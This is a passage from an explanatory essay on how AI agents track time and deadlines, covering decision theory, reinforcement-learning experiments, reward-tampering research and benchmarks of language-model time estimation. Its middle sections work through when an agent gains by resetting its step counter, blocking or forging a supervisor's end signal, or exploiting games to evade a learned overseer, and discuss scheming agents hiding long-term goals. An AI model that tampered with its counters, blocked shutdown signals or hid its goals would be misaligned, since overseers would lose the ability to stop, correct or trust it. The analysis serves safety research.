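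| Clocks that read 17:10 | $q$ if errors are independent | $q$ with a 0.1% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0109 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million million million | 0.0010 |

Once an agent has three clocks that depend on the same source, another one like them is almost useless. The agent would learn more from a clock that does not depend on that source.

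Agreement can even lower confidence, as Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed in *Too good to be true*. One example assumes that a witness at a fair police line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, where the suspect stands out, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Twenty witnesses would all pick a guilty suspect about twice in a million fair line-ups, but about 12% of the time in biased ones. Twenty identifications in a row therefore suggest bias, which leaves the question of guilt open. If 1% of line-ups are biased and guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

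The same thing could happen with clocks. Independent clocks normally differ slightly, so if several agree to the microsecond, they are probably copying one another.

Engineers who keep computers on time already plan for errors that affect several time sources at once. The Network Time Protocol is the standard way for computers to set their clocks over the internet. In *Network Time Protocol Best Current Practices*, Reilly, Stenn and Sibold (2019) recommend using at least four independent and diverse time sources. They warn that clocks from different manufacturers may contain the same chips or run the same faulty firmware, that satellite time services have had system-wide problems, and that an attacker who controls the network could corrupt every source at once.

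Time sources can also split into groups that give different times. Timekeepers occasionally add a leap second to keep official time in step with the Earth's rotation. In June 2015, some operators added it all at once and others spread it over several hours. Reilly and colleagues report that many computers had two sources of each kind and could not determine which pair was accurate. The pairs differed by at most a second, which would hardly matter for a paperclip order, but the case shows that four sources can provide only two independent readings.

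Asking other agents for the time has the same weakness if they all consult one clock. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents that drew on a shared feed of evidence accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when they settled the question by majority vote.

### When is it worth finding out the time?

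Another clock is worth consulting only if the reading could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent can learn the true time for certain, and that $g > c$, so acting before the deadline is worthwhile. If the deadline is still ahead, the agent acts and gains $g - c$. If the deadline has passed, it stops and loses nothing. Its expected gain with the information is $q(g - c)$. Without the information, its expected gain is $qg - c$ or zero, whichever is higher. The difference between these expected gains is the most the agent should give up to learn the time.

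For the second check at 17:10, with a cost of 0.0005, this comes to 0.0001 × 0.0004 = 0.00000004. The agent has almost no reason to look for a better clock. The stakes are higher if another shift at the factory would cost 10 and produce 1,000 paperclips worth 1 each:

| $q$ | What the agent does without more information | Value of learning the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Stops | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | Is indifferent | 9.9 |
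| 0.5 | Runs the shift | 5 |

Knowing the time is worth most when the agent is undecided. At $q = 0.5$, the agent would run the shift without this information, and having it would save the cost of a wasted shift in half of cases. Knowing the time is never worth more than the cost of the action it might prevent.

An agent that loses nothing by acting has no reason to check the time, because it would carry on whatever the clock showed. If its work does use up resources, it should use fewer of them to find out the time than it would use on the work itself. Doubt about a deadline is therefore unlikely to drive an agent to build ever more accurate clocks.

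This reasoning applies to an agent with one decision left, whether to act or stop. Before a deadline, knowing the time can also help an agent decide what to do first and how much risk to take. An agent with several decisions ahead may also be unsure how many it has already made.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, studied an agent of this kind, a driver going home from a bar. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. He cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one, and he has no device to keep count.

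A paperclip agent that loses its memory after every check could face the same choice. Suppose stopping without checking is worth 0, stopping after one check is worth 4, and running a second check is worth 1. Each time the agent decides whether to stop, it doesn't know whether it has already checked.

If the driver always does the same thing at an exit, he can't get home. He earns 0 if he always turns off and 1 if he always continues. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, he gets home with probability $p(1 - p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$. His expected payoff is

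$$4p(1 - p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives a simpler version of the problem, in which the driver succeeds only by turning off at the second exit. His best policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which gets him home a quarter of the time.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that choosing at random can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may face the same decision more than once without knowing it. A reliable counter would let the driver take the second exit every time and earn 4 instead of an expected 4/3, so it would be worth 8/3 to him. Partial information doesn't always help. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board found that in variants of the problem an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

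Forgetting is only one way to end up in the driver's position. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a driver who remembers every junction but can't work out that he has reached the seventeenth. They also describe, following a 1957 paper by Isbell, an organisation whose members have the same interests but can't pass messages to one another. Copies of an agent restored from the same saved state could fit that description.

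The driver's problem became famous because he seems to have reason to abandon the plan he made at the bar once he is on the road. Suppose he can't randomise and has decided to continue at every exit, for a payoff of 1. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off would then be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, so he wants to change his plan. Yet he has learned nothing, since he always knew he would reach an exit, and his preferences are the same as before. The new plan is unstable too. If he plans to turn off at every exit, the one he has reached must be the first, where turning off is worth 0.

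Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. With $p = 2/3$, the driver reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Three trips bring him to an exit five times on average, and three of those are at the first exit, so whenever he is at an exit he should think there is a 60% chance that it is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein let him choose a new $p$ at that point, for this exit and any later one. His expected payoff becomes

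$$0.6(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4(4 - 3p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/3$. The plan he made at the bar has him continue twice as often.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is "no paradox or inconsistency". They held that a driver at one exit controls only what he does there and must treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. The probability that he is now at the first exit is then 0.6. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, for an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Turning off is also worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

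Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argued that the problem should not place two points on the same route in a single state of knowledge. He treated the driver as two agents, each in charge of one exit, and arrived at the same plan. Piccione and Rubinstein replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that two separate agents could also settle into an arrangement where one always turns off and the other always continues. If each agent is equally likely to come first, this arrangement has an expected payoff of 2, which a single driver can't achieve.

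They also saw no reason to rule out a driver whose change of mind at one exit carries over to the next. The only plan that driver would not change on reconsidering it is to turn off at each exit with probability 5/9. Its expected payoff is about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the plan he made at the bar.

A program's designer can settle part of this dispute by deciding whether the program may revise its stopping rule during a run. Letting it revise the rule by Piccione and Rubinstein's formula would be a mistake. The driver collects one payoff per trip, but the formula averages over visits to exits, so it counts a trip twice if the driver reaches both exits. A driver who switched to $p = 1/3$ on every trip would earn 1 on average, no more than if he always drove to the motel. The designer can work out the best probability in advance and have the program use it at every decision.

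Researchers still use the model. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes work on how a forgetful agent should combine its beliefs about where it is with its rule for choosing, so that it never accepts a series of bets that is certain to lose money. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) applies causal decision theory, which judges an action only by its effects, to cases like the driver's. Like Aumann, Hart and Perry's analysis, this approach treats the agent's choices at other points as fixed.

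### Learning without knowing how much time is left

The driver knows the layout of the road and can calculate a plan. A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn from experience, and its training software may never include the time remaining in the agent's input. Pardo and colleagues investigated how much this omission matters.

To a learner that cannot tell how much time is left, episodes seem to end at random. If it spends a whole episode of $T$ steps in its starting state, that state seems to have a $1/T$ chance of ending the episode at each step. If it always leaves the state at once, the chance seems to be zero. The apparent risk of a state therefore changes during training as the learner's behaviour changes.

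One of their experiments used a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move carried a penalty of 1, staying still carried none, and an episode lasted three steps. An agent that was given the time went to the nearest reward if it could get there and otherwise stayed still. Without that information, an agent always set off for the nearest reward, even when it had too few steps left to reach it. During training, it had sometimes crossed the same squares with enough time to arrive, and its estimates combined those occasions with the ones when it had too little time.

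Another experiment put the agent in a car stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, the car could stay in line, with a 50% chance of moving up one place, or try to overtake, with an 80% chance of moving up and a 10% chance of a crash that ended the episode. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the exit. If the car has one place to go and two steps left, and the remaining 10% of attempts to overtake leave it where it is, the best plan is to stay in line once and then try to overtake if necessary. This succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. An agent that can't tell the last step from the one before has to behave the same way at both, so its best plan is to try to overtake each time, which succeeds with probability 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88%.

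In the full problem, the agent that knew the time learned to adjust its risks to both the distance and the steps remaining. Agents that did not know the time each learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking, which depended on the random seed used in training.

Pardo and colleagues then compared the two kinds of agent on 19 standard tasks in which simulated bodies learn to walk, hop, balance or reach. Both used proximal policy optimisation, a common learning algorithm. The only difference was that one kind also received the remaining time as an input, given as a number between −1 and 1. They trained each version ten times per task and measured its total reward per episode. Overall, the agents given the time scored higher and learned more steadily.

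The size of the gap depended on the discount factor. At 0.99, the two versions often improved together at first, until the agents that weren't given the time stopped progressing. By then they could survive until the time limit, and the same posture could lead to a large future reward early in an episode but almost none near the end. Without discounting, training often collapsed for the agents that weren't given the time. In a pole-balancing task, the agent that knew the time learned that its expected future reward falls as the end approaches, while the other estimated the same value throughout.

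Agents that don't know the time often perform reasonably well anyway. The time limit may be so distant that they seldom reach it, or they may be able to infer the time from other inputs. A walking robot, for example, can tell how long it has been going from the distance it has covered. None of these agents could act after the deadline, because the episode ended there. The experiments therefore measure how much worse an agent performs when it doesn't know how much time is left, and provide no evidence that it would carry on too long.

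The Farama Foundation's rule that an agent must be able to observe a built-in time limit is now standard advice. Gymnasium includes a component, `TimeAwareObservation`, that adds the current step number to the agent's observations. The step number is enough if every episode has the same length; otherwise the agent needs the number of steps remaining. Pardo and colleagues suggest that a physical robot could use a real clock instead. In each case, the agent learns to rely on the recorded time, and nothing in training teaches it to distrust that record as long as every episode ends when the time runs out.

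## When does an agent gain by changing the clock or the end signal?

An agent that relies on recorded time may be able to change the record. Whether it gains by doing so depends on how the designer wrote the deadline and on the reward it receives at each step.

Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point per step, and its designer intends it to work for 1,000 steps. An honest run earns at most 1,000 points. The agent can also take 50 steps to reset its step counter to zero. It earns nothing during those steps, and the counter keeps rising until the reset. This example does not come from a published source.

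### Delaying the end

If the run ends when the counter reads 1,000, a reset gives the agent more time. An agent that resets at the very start gains nothing, because it spends 50 steps on the reset and then earns the same 1,000 points it would have earned anyway. It earns more by working for 950 steps, finishing the reset just before the counter reaches 1,000, and then working for another 1,000 steps, for a total of 1,950 points. Each further reset adds 950. The best time to tamper is therefore near the end, so a tester who watched only the first few hundred steps would see no tampering.

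The reset doesn't have to be reliable. If it works with probability $p$, and a failed attempt only uses up the 50 steps, the agent's expected score is 950 + 1,000$p$ points. This is more than 1,000 whenever $p$ is above 5%. If a failed attempt erased the whole score, the expected score would be 1,950$p$ points, which is more than 1,000 only if $p$ is above about 51%.

Discounting can remove the incentive to reset. With a discount factor of 0.99, the last 50 honest steps are worth 39.5 points when the agent has to decide, and the 1,000 steps after a reset are worth 60.5, so the agent gains by resetting. With a factor of 0.98, the values are 31.8 and 18.2, so the agent finishes honestly. The agent no longer gains by resetting once the discount cuts a reward by more than half over the 50 steps that the reset takes.

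If true time sets the deadline, points earned after it do not count, whatever the counter reads. A reset then only uses up 50 steps and leaves the agent with 950 points. But the agent can still gain if the harness uses the counter to stop the run and the counter runs fast. In the paperclip factory, 1,000 actions at three seconds each end at 16:50, ten minutes before the deadline. An agent that earned a point per action until 17:00 could use 50 steps to reset the counter and gain the 200 actions that fit in the last ten minutes, for a total of 1,150 points. If the person or program awarding the points reads the time from the counter, recorded time in effect sets the agent's deadline.

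Suppose a supervisor ends the run by sending a signal after 1,000 steps, and blocking the signal takes 50 steps. An agent that blocks it has 950 points at step 1,000, reaches an honest agent's total at step 1,050, and keeps earning points until someone stops it another way. It has to block the signal only once, whereas it would have to reset the counter every 1,000 steps.

Sometimes the agent gains by sending the signal early. Suppose it has 32 sound paperclips with 400 steps left, and its utility is 1 if it has 32 sound paperclips when the signal arrives and 0 otherwise. At each step there is a 0.1% chance that somebody knocks over the tray and damages them. The paperclips have a 67% chance of surviving all 400 steps, so forging the signal now raises the agent's expected utility by 0.33. An agent with only 31 paperclips would instead gain by blocking the signal until it had made one more.

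### How the sign of the reward changes the direction

Designers often give a small negative reward at each step to encourage speed. Suppose an agent receives −1 per step until it finishes its task, which takes 300 steps, or until the step counter reads 1,000. If it does the task, it scores −300. If it can instead push the counter to 1,000 in 50 steps, it scores −50 and leaves the task undone. The designer would have to add a bonus of more than 250 for finishing the task to make doing it score higher than changing the counter.

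Another way to encourage speed is to award 1,000 points for a finished task, minus the number of steps on the counter. An agent that takes 300 steps and leaves the counter alone scores 700. If it resets the counter just before finishing, it scores almost 1,000. Both rewards are meant to encourage speed, but an agent gains under the first by making the counter run fast and under the second by making it read too low.

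| Reward | Recorded time | True time | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive at each step | Hold the counter back | No gain from the change itself | Block or delay the signal |
| Negative at each step | Push the counter forward | No gain from the change itself | Forge or hasten the signal |
| Score for finishing quickly | Make the clock under-report | No gain from the change itself | Report completion early |

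In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a version of the first two rows for idealised agents. They start from AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next may add to less than 1. For example, if it gives 0.7 to one observation and 0.2 to the only other, 0.1 is missing. They interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

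They showed that, for an agent, death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and that gives a reward of 0 forever. Nobody has to program the 0, because a run that has stopped adds nothing to the total. They then considered an agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, it avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If all its rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

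This means that adding the same constant to every reward can reverse what the agent does. If $G$ is the sum of the rewards over $T$ steps, adding $c$ to each one gives

$$G' = (R_1 + c) + (R_2 + c) + \dots + (R_T + c) = G + cT.$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $cT$ to the total for a plan that lasts $T$ steps. If every plan lasts equally long, this doesn't change which plan is best. If the agent can influence $T$, a positive $c$ favours longer runs and a negative $c$ favours shorter ones. Suppose each step gives a reward of 0.4, so working for 1,000 steps earns 400 points and ending the run after 50 steps earns 20. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes these totals to −600 and −30, so the agent now does better by ending the run early. Multiplying every reward by a positive number would not change which plan is best. Nor would subtracting 1 if the agent also received −1 for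 each of the 950 steps after it stopped, since both plans would then lose 1,000 points.

The paper tentatively suggests that designers could use this as a safeguard. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. The paper acknowledges that such an agent would be a safety risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself would be hard. An agent that couldn't reach its own off switch might also gain by behaving so badly that somebody else switched it off.

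They also found that AIXI becomes more confident of its survival the longer it survives danger, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose an agent starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses, that its run has a 1% chance of ending at each step and that its run never ends. If the run is still going after 1,000 steps, the odds favour the second hypothesis by about 23,000 to 1. The agent would then have little reason to use 50 steps to block an end signal it no longer expected. Ordinary reinforcement learning differs because training continues across thousands of episodes, and their endings affect what the agent learns.

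### Drawing the clock in a causal diagram

The calculations above show whether an agent gains by tampering in one example. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to find out whether it could gain at all. These diagrams show the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

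In their account, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event increases the reward it observes. In a diagram, changing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows leading from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. For a deadline in recorded time, there is such a path:

$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{counter} \rightarrow \text{run continues} \rightarrow \text{later reward}.$$

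If a signal sets the deadline, the message takes the counter's place in the diagram. If true time sets it, the agent's actions may still affect the counter, but no arrow leads from the counter to the end of the rewards, and the agent cannot affect true time. The counter then influences only the agent's later decisions, because the agent may read it. A dotted arrow shows this influence.

Everitt and colleagues give a second rule. If every path from an object to a reward passes through one of the agent's own actions, the agent's only reason to influence the object is to make it more informative about something else. An agent whose deadline is set by true time might therefore repair a faulty clock, but it has no reason to falsify one. If the harness instead stops the run when the counter reaches 1,000, whatever the true time, the counter also affects whether the agent can act. This restores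 a direct path to the reward, through which the agent in the factory gained 150 points.

The test can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one. If every step gives a reward of 0, the counter still lies on a path to later rewards, but the agent gains nothing by changing it. A path also doesn't show whether the agent would do better with a faster or a slower counter, or whether the change is worth taking 50 steps to make.

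The test also depends on the diagram being accurate. A designer may leave out the arrow from the agent's actions to the counter because the two seem to be in separate parts of the computer. But Everitt and colleagues report that in some versions of *Super Mario*, a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent that found the sequence might be able to change any number in the game's memory, including a timer.

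### What the standard model leaves out

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent acts and receives a reward, and the state changes in a way that depends only on the current state and the action. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that this model assumes secure feedback, meaning that the agent always receives the reward the designer specified, whatever it does. The time-limit counter in Gymnasium is similarly protected, because the code keeps it outside the simulated world, where an agent steering a racing car cannot reach it. Training in such a simulator can't reveal whether the agent would reset the counter if it could.

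Kumar and colleagues added a corruption function to the model. It takes the true feedback and the state of the world, and returns the feedback the agent receives. The agent can therefore change the feedback it receives by changing the state of the world. The designer still judges the agent by the true reward, which the agent cannot alter.

REALab is a simulated world built on this model, with tasks such as collecting apples. The agent's only reward signal is the distance between two blocks that it can push, a base block and an offset block. If the base block is at 0 and the software sets the offset block at 3, the agent reads a reward of 3. If the agent then pushes the offset block to 5, it reads 5 until the software next moves that block. If it pushes the base block to −2 instead, every later reading is 2 too high, because the software keeps placing the offset block relative to the base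 block's original position.

Clocks have the same two weaknesses. Many programs measure elapsed time by subtracting a stored start time from the current time. An agent that alters the displayed result gains only until the next update, but altering the start time makes every later reading wrong.

Kumar and colleagues also count interfering with a supervisor's ability to halt an agent as tampering. Their paper describes the platform and leaves extensive experiments to later work, so it shows how to test for tampering but not how often agents would tamper.

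### Two early game players

Two older programs found ways to control when a game ended, using only the moves available to any player. In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy described a program that learned to play Nintendo games. It studied a recording of a person playing, found numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise, and searched for button presses that would raise them further. It was bad at *Tetris*, and when the next piece was about to end the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

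The program paused the game, which is an ordinary part of play and did not change a clock. The loss was due in game time, which stops during a pause, so the program could put it off for as long as the console was on. Pausing would not have delayed a deadline set by true time.

In the second game, *Road Runner*, a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. Learning agents were already known to use a trick that *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls the Score Exploit. The agent lets the coyote kill it at a precise moment and then repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master.

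The rule that an agent with positive rewards delays the end assumes that nothing follows the end. In *Road Runner* another life follows, so the agent compares what it could earn in its current life with what it could earn after a restart. An agent in a harness that restarts failed runs could face the same choice.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent these deaths. One of them watched the agent for about four and a half hours and blocked any move that would have killed it on Level 1. They then trained a second program to imitate these decisions and take over the blocking. At first, deaths were rare. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version of the trick, running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the coyote. The blocking program apparently failed to detect the danger because this position looked unlike its training examples. Deaths rose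 almost to the level of an agent with no overseer. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training examples and retrained the blocking program, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The rate with no oversight was 0.005.

Neither program needed to understand what a deadline was. Murphy's searched ahead for button presses that kept its numbers high. The *Road Runner* agent found its trick through random exploration, and the extra points reinforced it. An agent that can change its step counter during training could learn to reset it in the same way.

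### Does a trained agent pursue reward at all?

The calculations in this section assume that the agent chooses whatever brings the most reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. It uses reward to make the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Turner gives the example of a person who trains an AI by pressing a button when it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever made the AI notice the rubbish and pick it up. If the AI later works out that the button produces its reward, it still has no clear reason to press the button, because its training never strengthened thoughts about the button.

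One objection is that training selects agents for getting a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects equally for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their aim.

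In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly from its rewards, without a model of the world, such as the proximal policy optimisation that Pardo and colleagues used. He also accepts that AIXI maximises reward, since its definition requires it to, but he doubts that AIXI resembles any system people will train. He therefore does not dispute the theorems about AIXI, but he questions what they imply for real agents.

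Turner had not yet analysed what happens when training begins with a language model. This could matter because a language model has read about rewards and scores before reinforcement learning starts, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the beginning. Others rejected the argument more broadly. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, the writer Gwern maintained that many reinforcement-learning algorithms do make reward the target. The person who posted it asked for proofs or experiments that would settle when this happens.

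Even if Turner is right, an agent may still tamper with its deadline. He grants that an AI that happened to press its reward button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and he advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee this effect. An agent can also gain from a later deadline without valuing reward. A robot that cares only about clean rooms can clean more of them if its run lasts another hour, but falsifying its speed score would not make any room cleaner. Turner's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that agents will falsify scores than that they will delay endings.

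### Where the training pressure stops

The sums also assume that the agent cares only about rewards up to the end of the episode. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that can have different boundaries. The intuitive episode is a natural unit the designers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period in which consequences can affect how training adjusts the agent. If training runs from January to July, the incentivised episode can't be longer than six months, but it may well be longer than one game.

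Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an agent that makes one choice a day. It can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers call each day an episode. Taking always earns 1 point more that day than giving, but an agent that gives every day receives 10 points a day instead of the 1 it would get by always taking. An agent trained to care only about today should take the point.

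*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) tested learning algorithms on a game of this kind. Carlsmith reports that simple policy-gradient methods learned to take the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action has earned, sometimes learned to give on almost 90% of days, although it was set to ignore all later rewards. In a ten-day streak of giving after a day of taking, the agent earns nothing on the first day and 10 on each of the others, an average of 9. In a ten-day streak of taking after a day of giving, it earns 11 on the first day and 1 on each of the others, an average of 2. Giving therefore looks better, even though taking would have earned more on any single day.

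Selecting among trained agents can have a similar effect. In another of Carlsmith's examples, designers train 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice points in early games to do better in the last would be more likely to be kept. In these cases, training also rewards results that come after a counter has ended a game or a day, and the designers may not realise it.

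The agent's goal can also extend beyond the period that training rewards. An agent that trains in ten-minute runs to collect gold coins might learn to want coins within the ten minutes, or as many coins as possible over all time. The two goals earn the same reward if the agent has no chance to give up coins now for more coins after the run ends. Carlsmith notes that designers could create such chances and penalise the agent for taking them. But an agent that understood its training might decline the trade to hide its long-term goal and keep it.

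Carlsmith also thinks an agent may not measure time by the calendar. Training might teach it that it has 100 clicks, a certain number of tokens or 1,000 simulated steps. An agent limited to 100 clicks gains nothing by setting back the computer's clock, but it may gain by altering the click count.

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* separates reward-seeking agents that value reward under one fixed process from those that value reward under whatever process is actually in use. Similarly, one agent might value reward during its first 1,000 steps, while another might value reward until the run ends. Only the second agent gains by resetting the counter. If every training run lasts exactly 1,000 steps and the counter is out of reach, both agents behave identically and earn the same reward, so the designer cannot tell which one training has produced.

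## Do present AI agents know how much time has passed, and do they stop when they are done?

An agent needs some idea of how much time is left to plan around a deadline or to gain by moving it. A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer the time left from the text in its context. It also does not run between the harness's calls.

### Where a language model gets the time

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) considers what a model could infer about elapsed time during a conversation. The model can't tell how long a user took to reply, because a message looks the same whether it arrived after five seconds or five hours. Message length is a poor guide too, since the user may have typed a short message slowly or pasted a long one at once. The model produces its own text at a steadier rate, so it could use the length of that text as a rough clock.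 At 50 tokens a second, for example, 3,000 tokens take a minute.

To test whether models make this connection, Wang and colleagues showed six open models 300 pairs of replies and asked which reply in each pair had taken longer to write. The prompt said that one model had written both at a constant speed. The models chose correctly 67% to 92% of the time. The researchers then added token counts and timestamps, with the timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time, as if a faster machine had written it. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters mostly followed the token counts, and their accuracy fell to 13% and 16%. Two models trained to reason at length before answering followed the timestamps and scored 94% and 99%.

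A working agent has a harder problem, because it may not know how fast it generates text, and that speed may vary. Tools make the amount of text an even less reliable guide to elapsed time. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a run with little text can still take a long time if one tool is slow.

Agents find other clues about how much time has passed. For example, test output shows that a program finished in 2.34 seconds, and a file listing shows when each file last changed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found such clues in every transcript they examined, and many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. The agents could also check the computer's clock.

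None of this lets the model reject a wrong clock. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose actions such as refreshing old data, and fed it the elapsed seconds as a number inside its calculations instead of as text. It chose correctly 93% of the time. Accuracy fell to 55% when the researchers withheld the number, and to 33% when they gave it the elapsed time from a different example, in which case it often chose the action that would have been right for the false time. With similar training, an ordinary timestamp in the prompt brought accuracy to 99%.

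### Estimating a run before and after it happens

AgentTime, a benchmark by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, measures whether an agent can predict how long a task will take, judge afterwards how long it took, and work for a requested time. Its 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and range from answering exam questions to training another AI model. The main experiments tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. A timer outside the container measured how long each run took.

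To test the second of these skills, the researchers asked each agent how long its finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. They measured errors as factors, so estimates of 5 and 20 minutes for a 10-minute run are both off by a factor of 2. With time clues visible, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07. It rose to 5.38 after the researchers removed the timestamps, the other explicit clues and the model's stored reasoning. Fable's and Astra's typical errors rose to about 2.6.

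Much of Sol's error came from short science questions in a benchmark called GPQA. Without those questions, its typical error was 1.7, compared with 2.0 for Fable and 1.4 for Astra. Sol was the only agent that always gave a number when first asked. Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers, so the researchers had to ask again for a best guess.

Even with clues, the agents may have relied on something as simple as the number of events in the transcript. In an earlier study of 200 runs per harness, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that this count had a correlation of 0.91 with the true runtime in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The agents' own estimates correlated slightly less, at 0.86 and 0.48.

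Predictions were less accurate than estimates made afterwards. Each agent forecast how long a task would take, then did the task in a separate run with no requested duration or time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median run lasted 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Their typical errors were factors of 2.6, 2.9 and 3.8 respectively. The agents usually overestimated, unlike people, who tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

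Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an earlier study of runtime prediction, Garikaparthi's *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), which also found substantial errors across models and tasks. It did not test agents in their usual harnesses or on runs of several hours. AgentTime does both, and suggests that newer models are better at telling long tasks from short ones. In its preliminary work, two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, usually predicted about 90 minutes for a programming task, whether it was short or long. That was close to Opus 4.8's average runtime of 85 minutes but far above GPT-5.5's average of 17.5. The three newer agents' forecasts rose roughly in proportion to their runtimes, though these agents were also tested on a wider range of tasks.

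### Turning a time into a decision

An agent may know the time and still fail to act on it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of language-model agents negotiate a job contract in 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time it would take to speak it at 150 words a minute. In one version, the agents learned the time limit at the start and got no updates. In the other, every incoming message also showed how many seconds were left.

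Agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations without the countdown and in 97 of 300 with it. Their offers were about equally generous either way, but they accepted offers much more often when they could see the countdown. The model had the bargaining skill to reach deals, since at least 98% of negotiations ended in one when the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number of seconds.

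A repeated reminder that the deadline was approaching produced even more deals than the countdown, although it contained no number, which suggests that the agents' problem was not simply that they didn't know the time. Repeating the original time limit at every turn raised the deal rate from 2.3% to only 6.7%, compared with 23.0% for the countdown. Telling the model to keep its own estimate of the remaining time raised the rate to 35.7%, but the same instruction made GPT-5-mini slightly worse.

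The countdown also helped some models more than others. GPT-4.1 rose from 44.7% to 72.0%, while a small Qwen model stayed at about 31%. The difference was statistically significant for only five of the ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached too few deals under either condition for its results to show much about how well it tracks time.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, studied a different decision, whether an agent should look something up again. An agent may need to recheck a share price after a minute, but not the radius of the Earth. They built 1,864 conversations and made three versions of each, with different amounts of time passing before the user's last question. Human annotators judged whether the agent should answer from what it already knew or use a tool to check. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases where the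 annotators clearly agreed.

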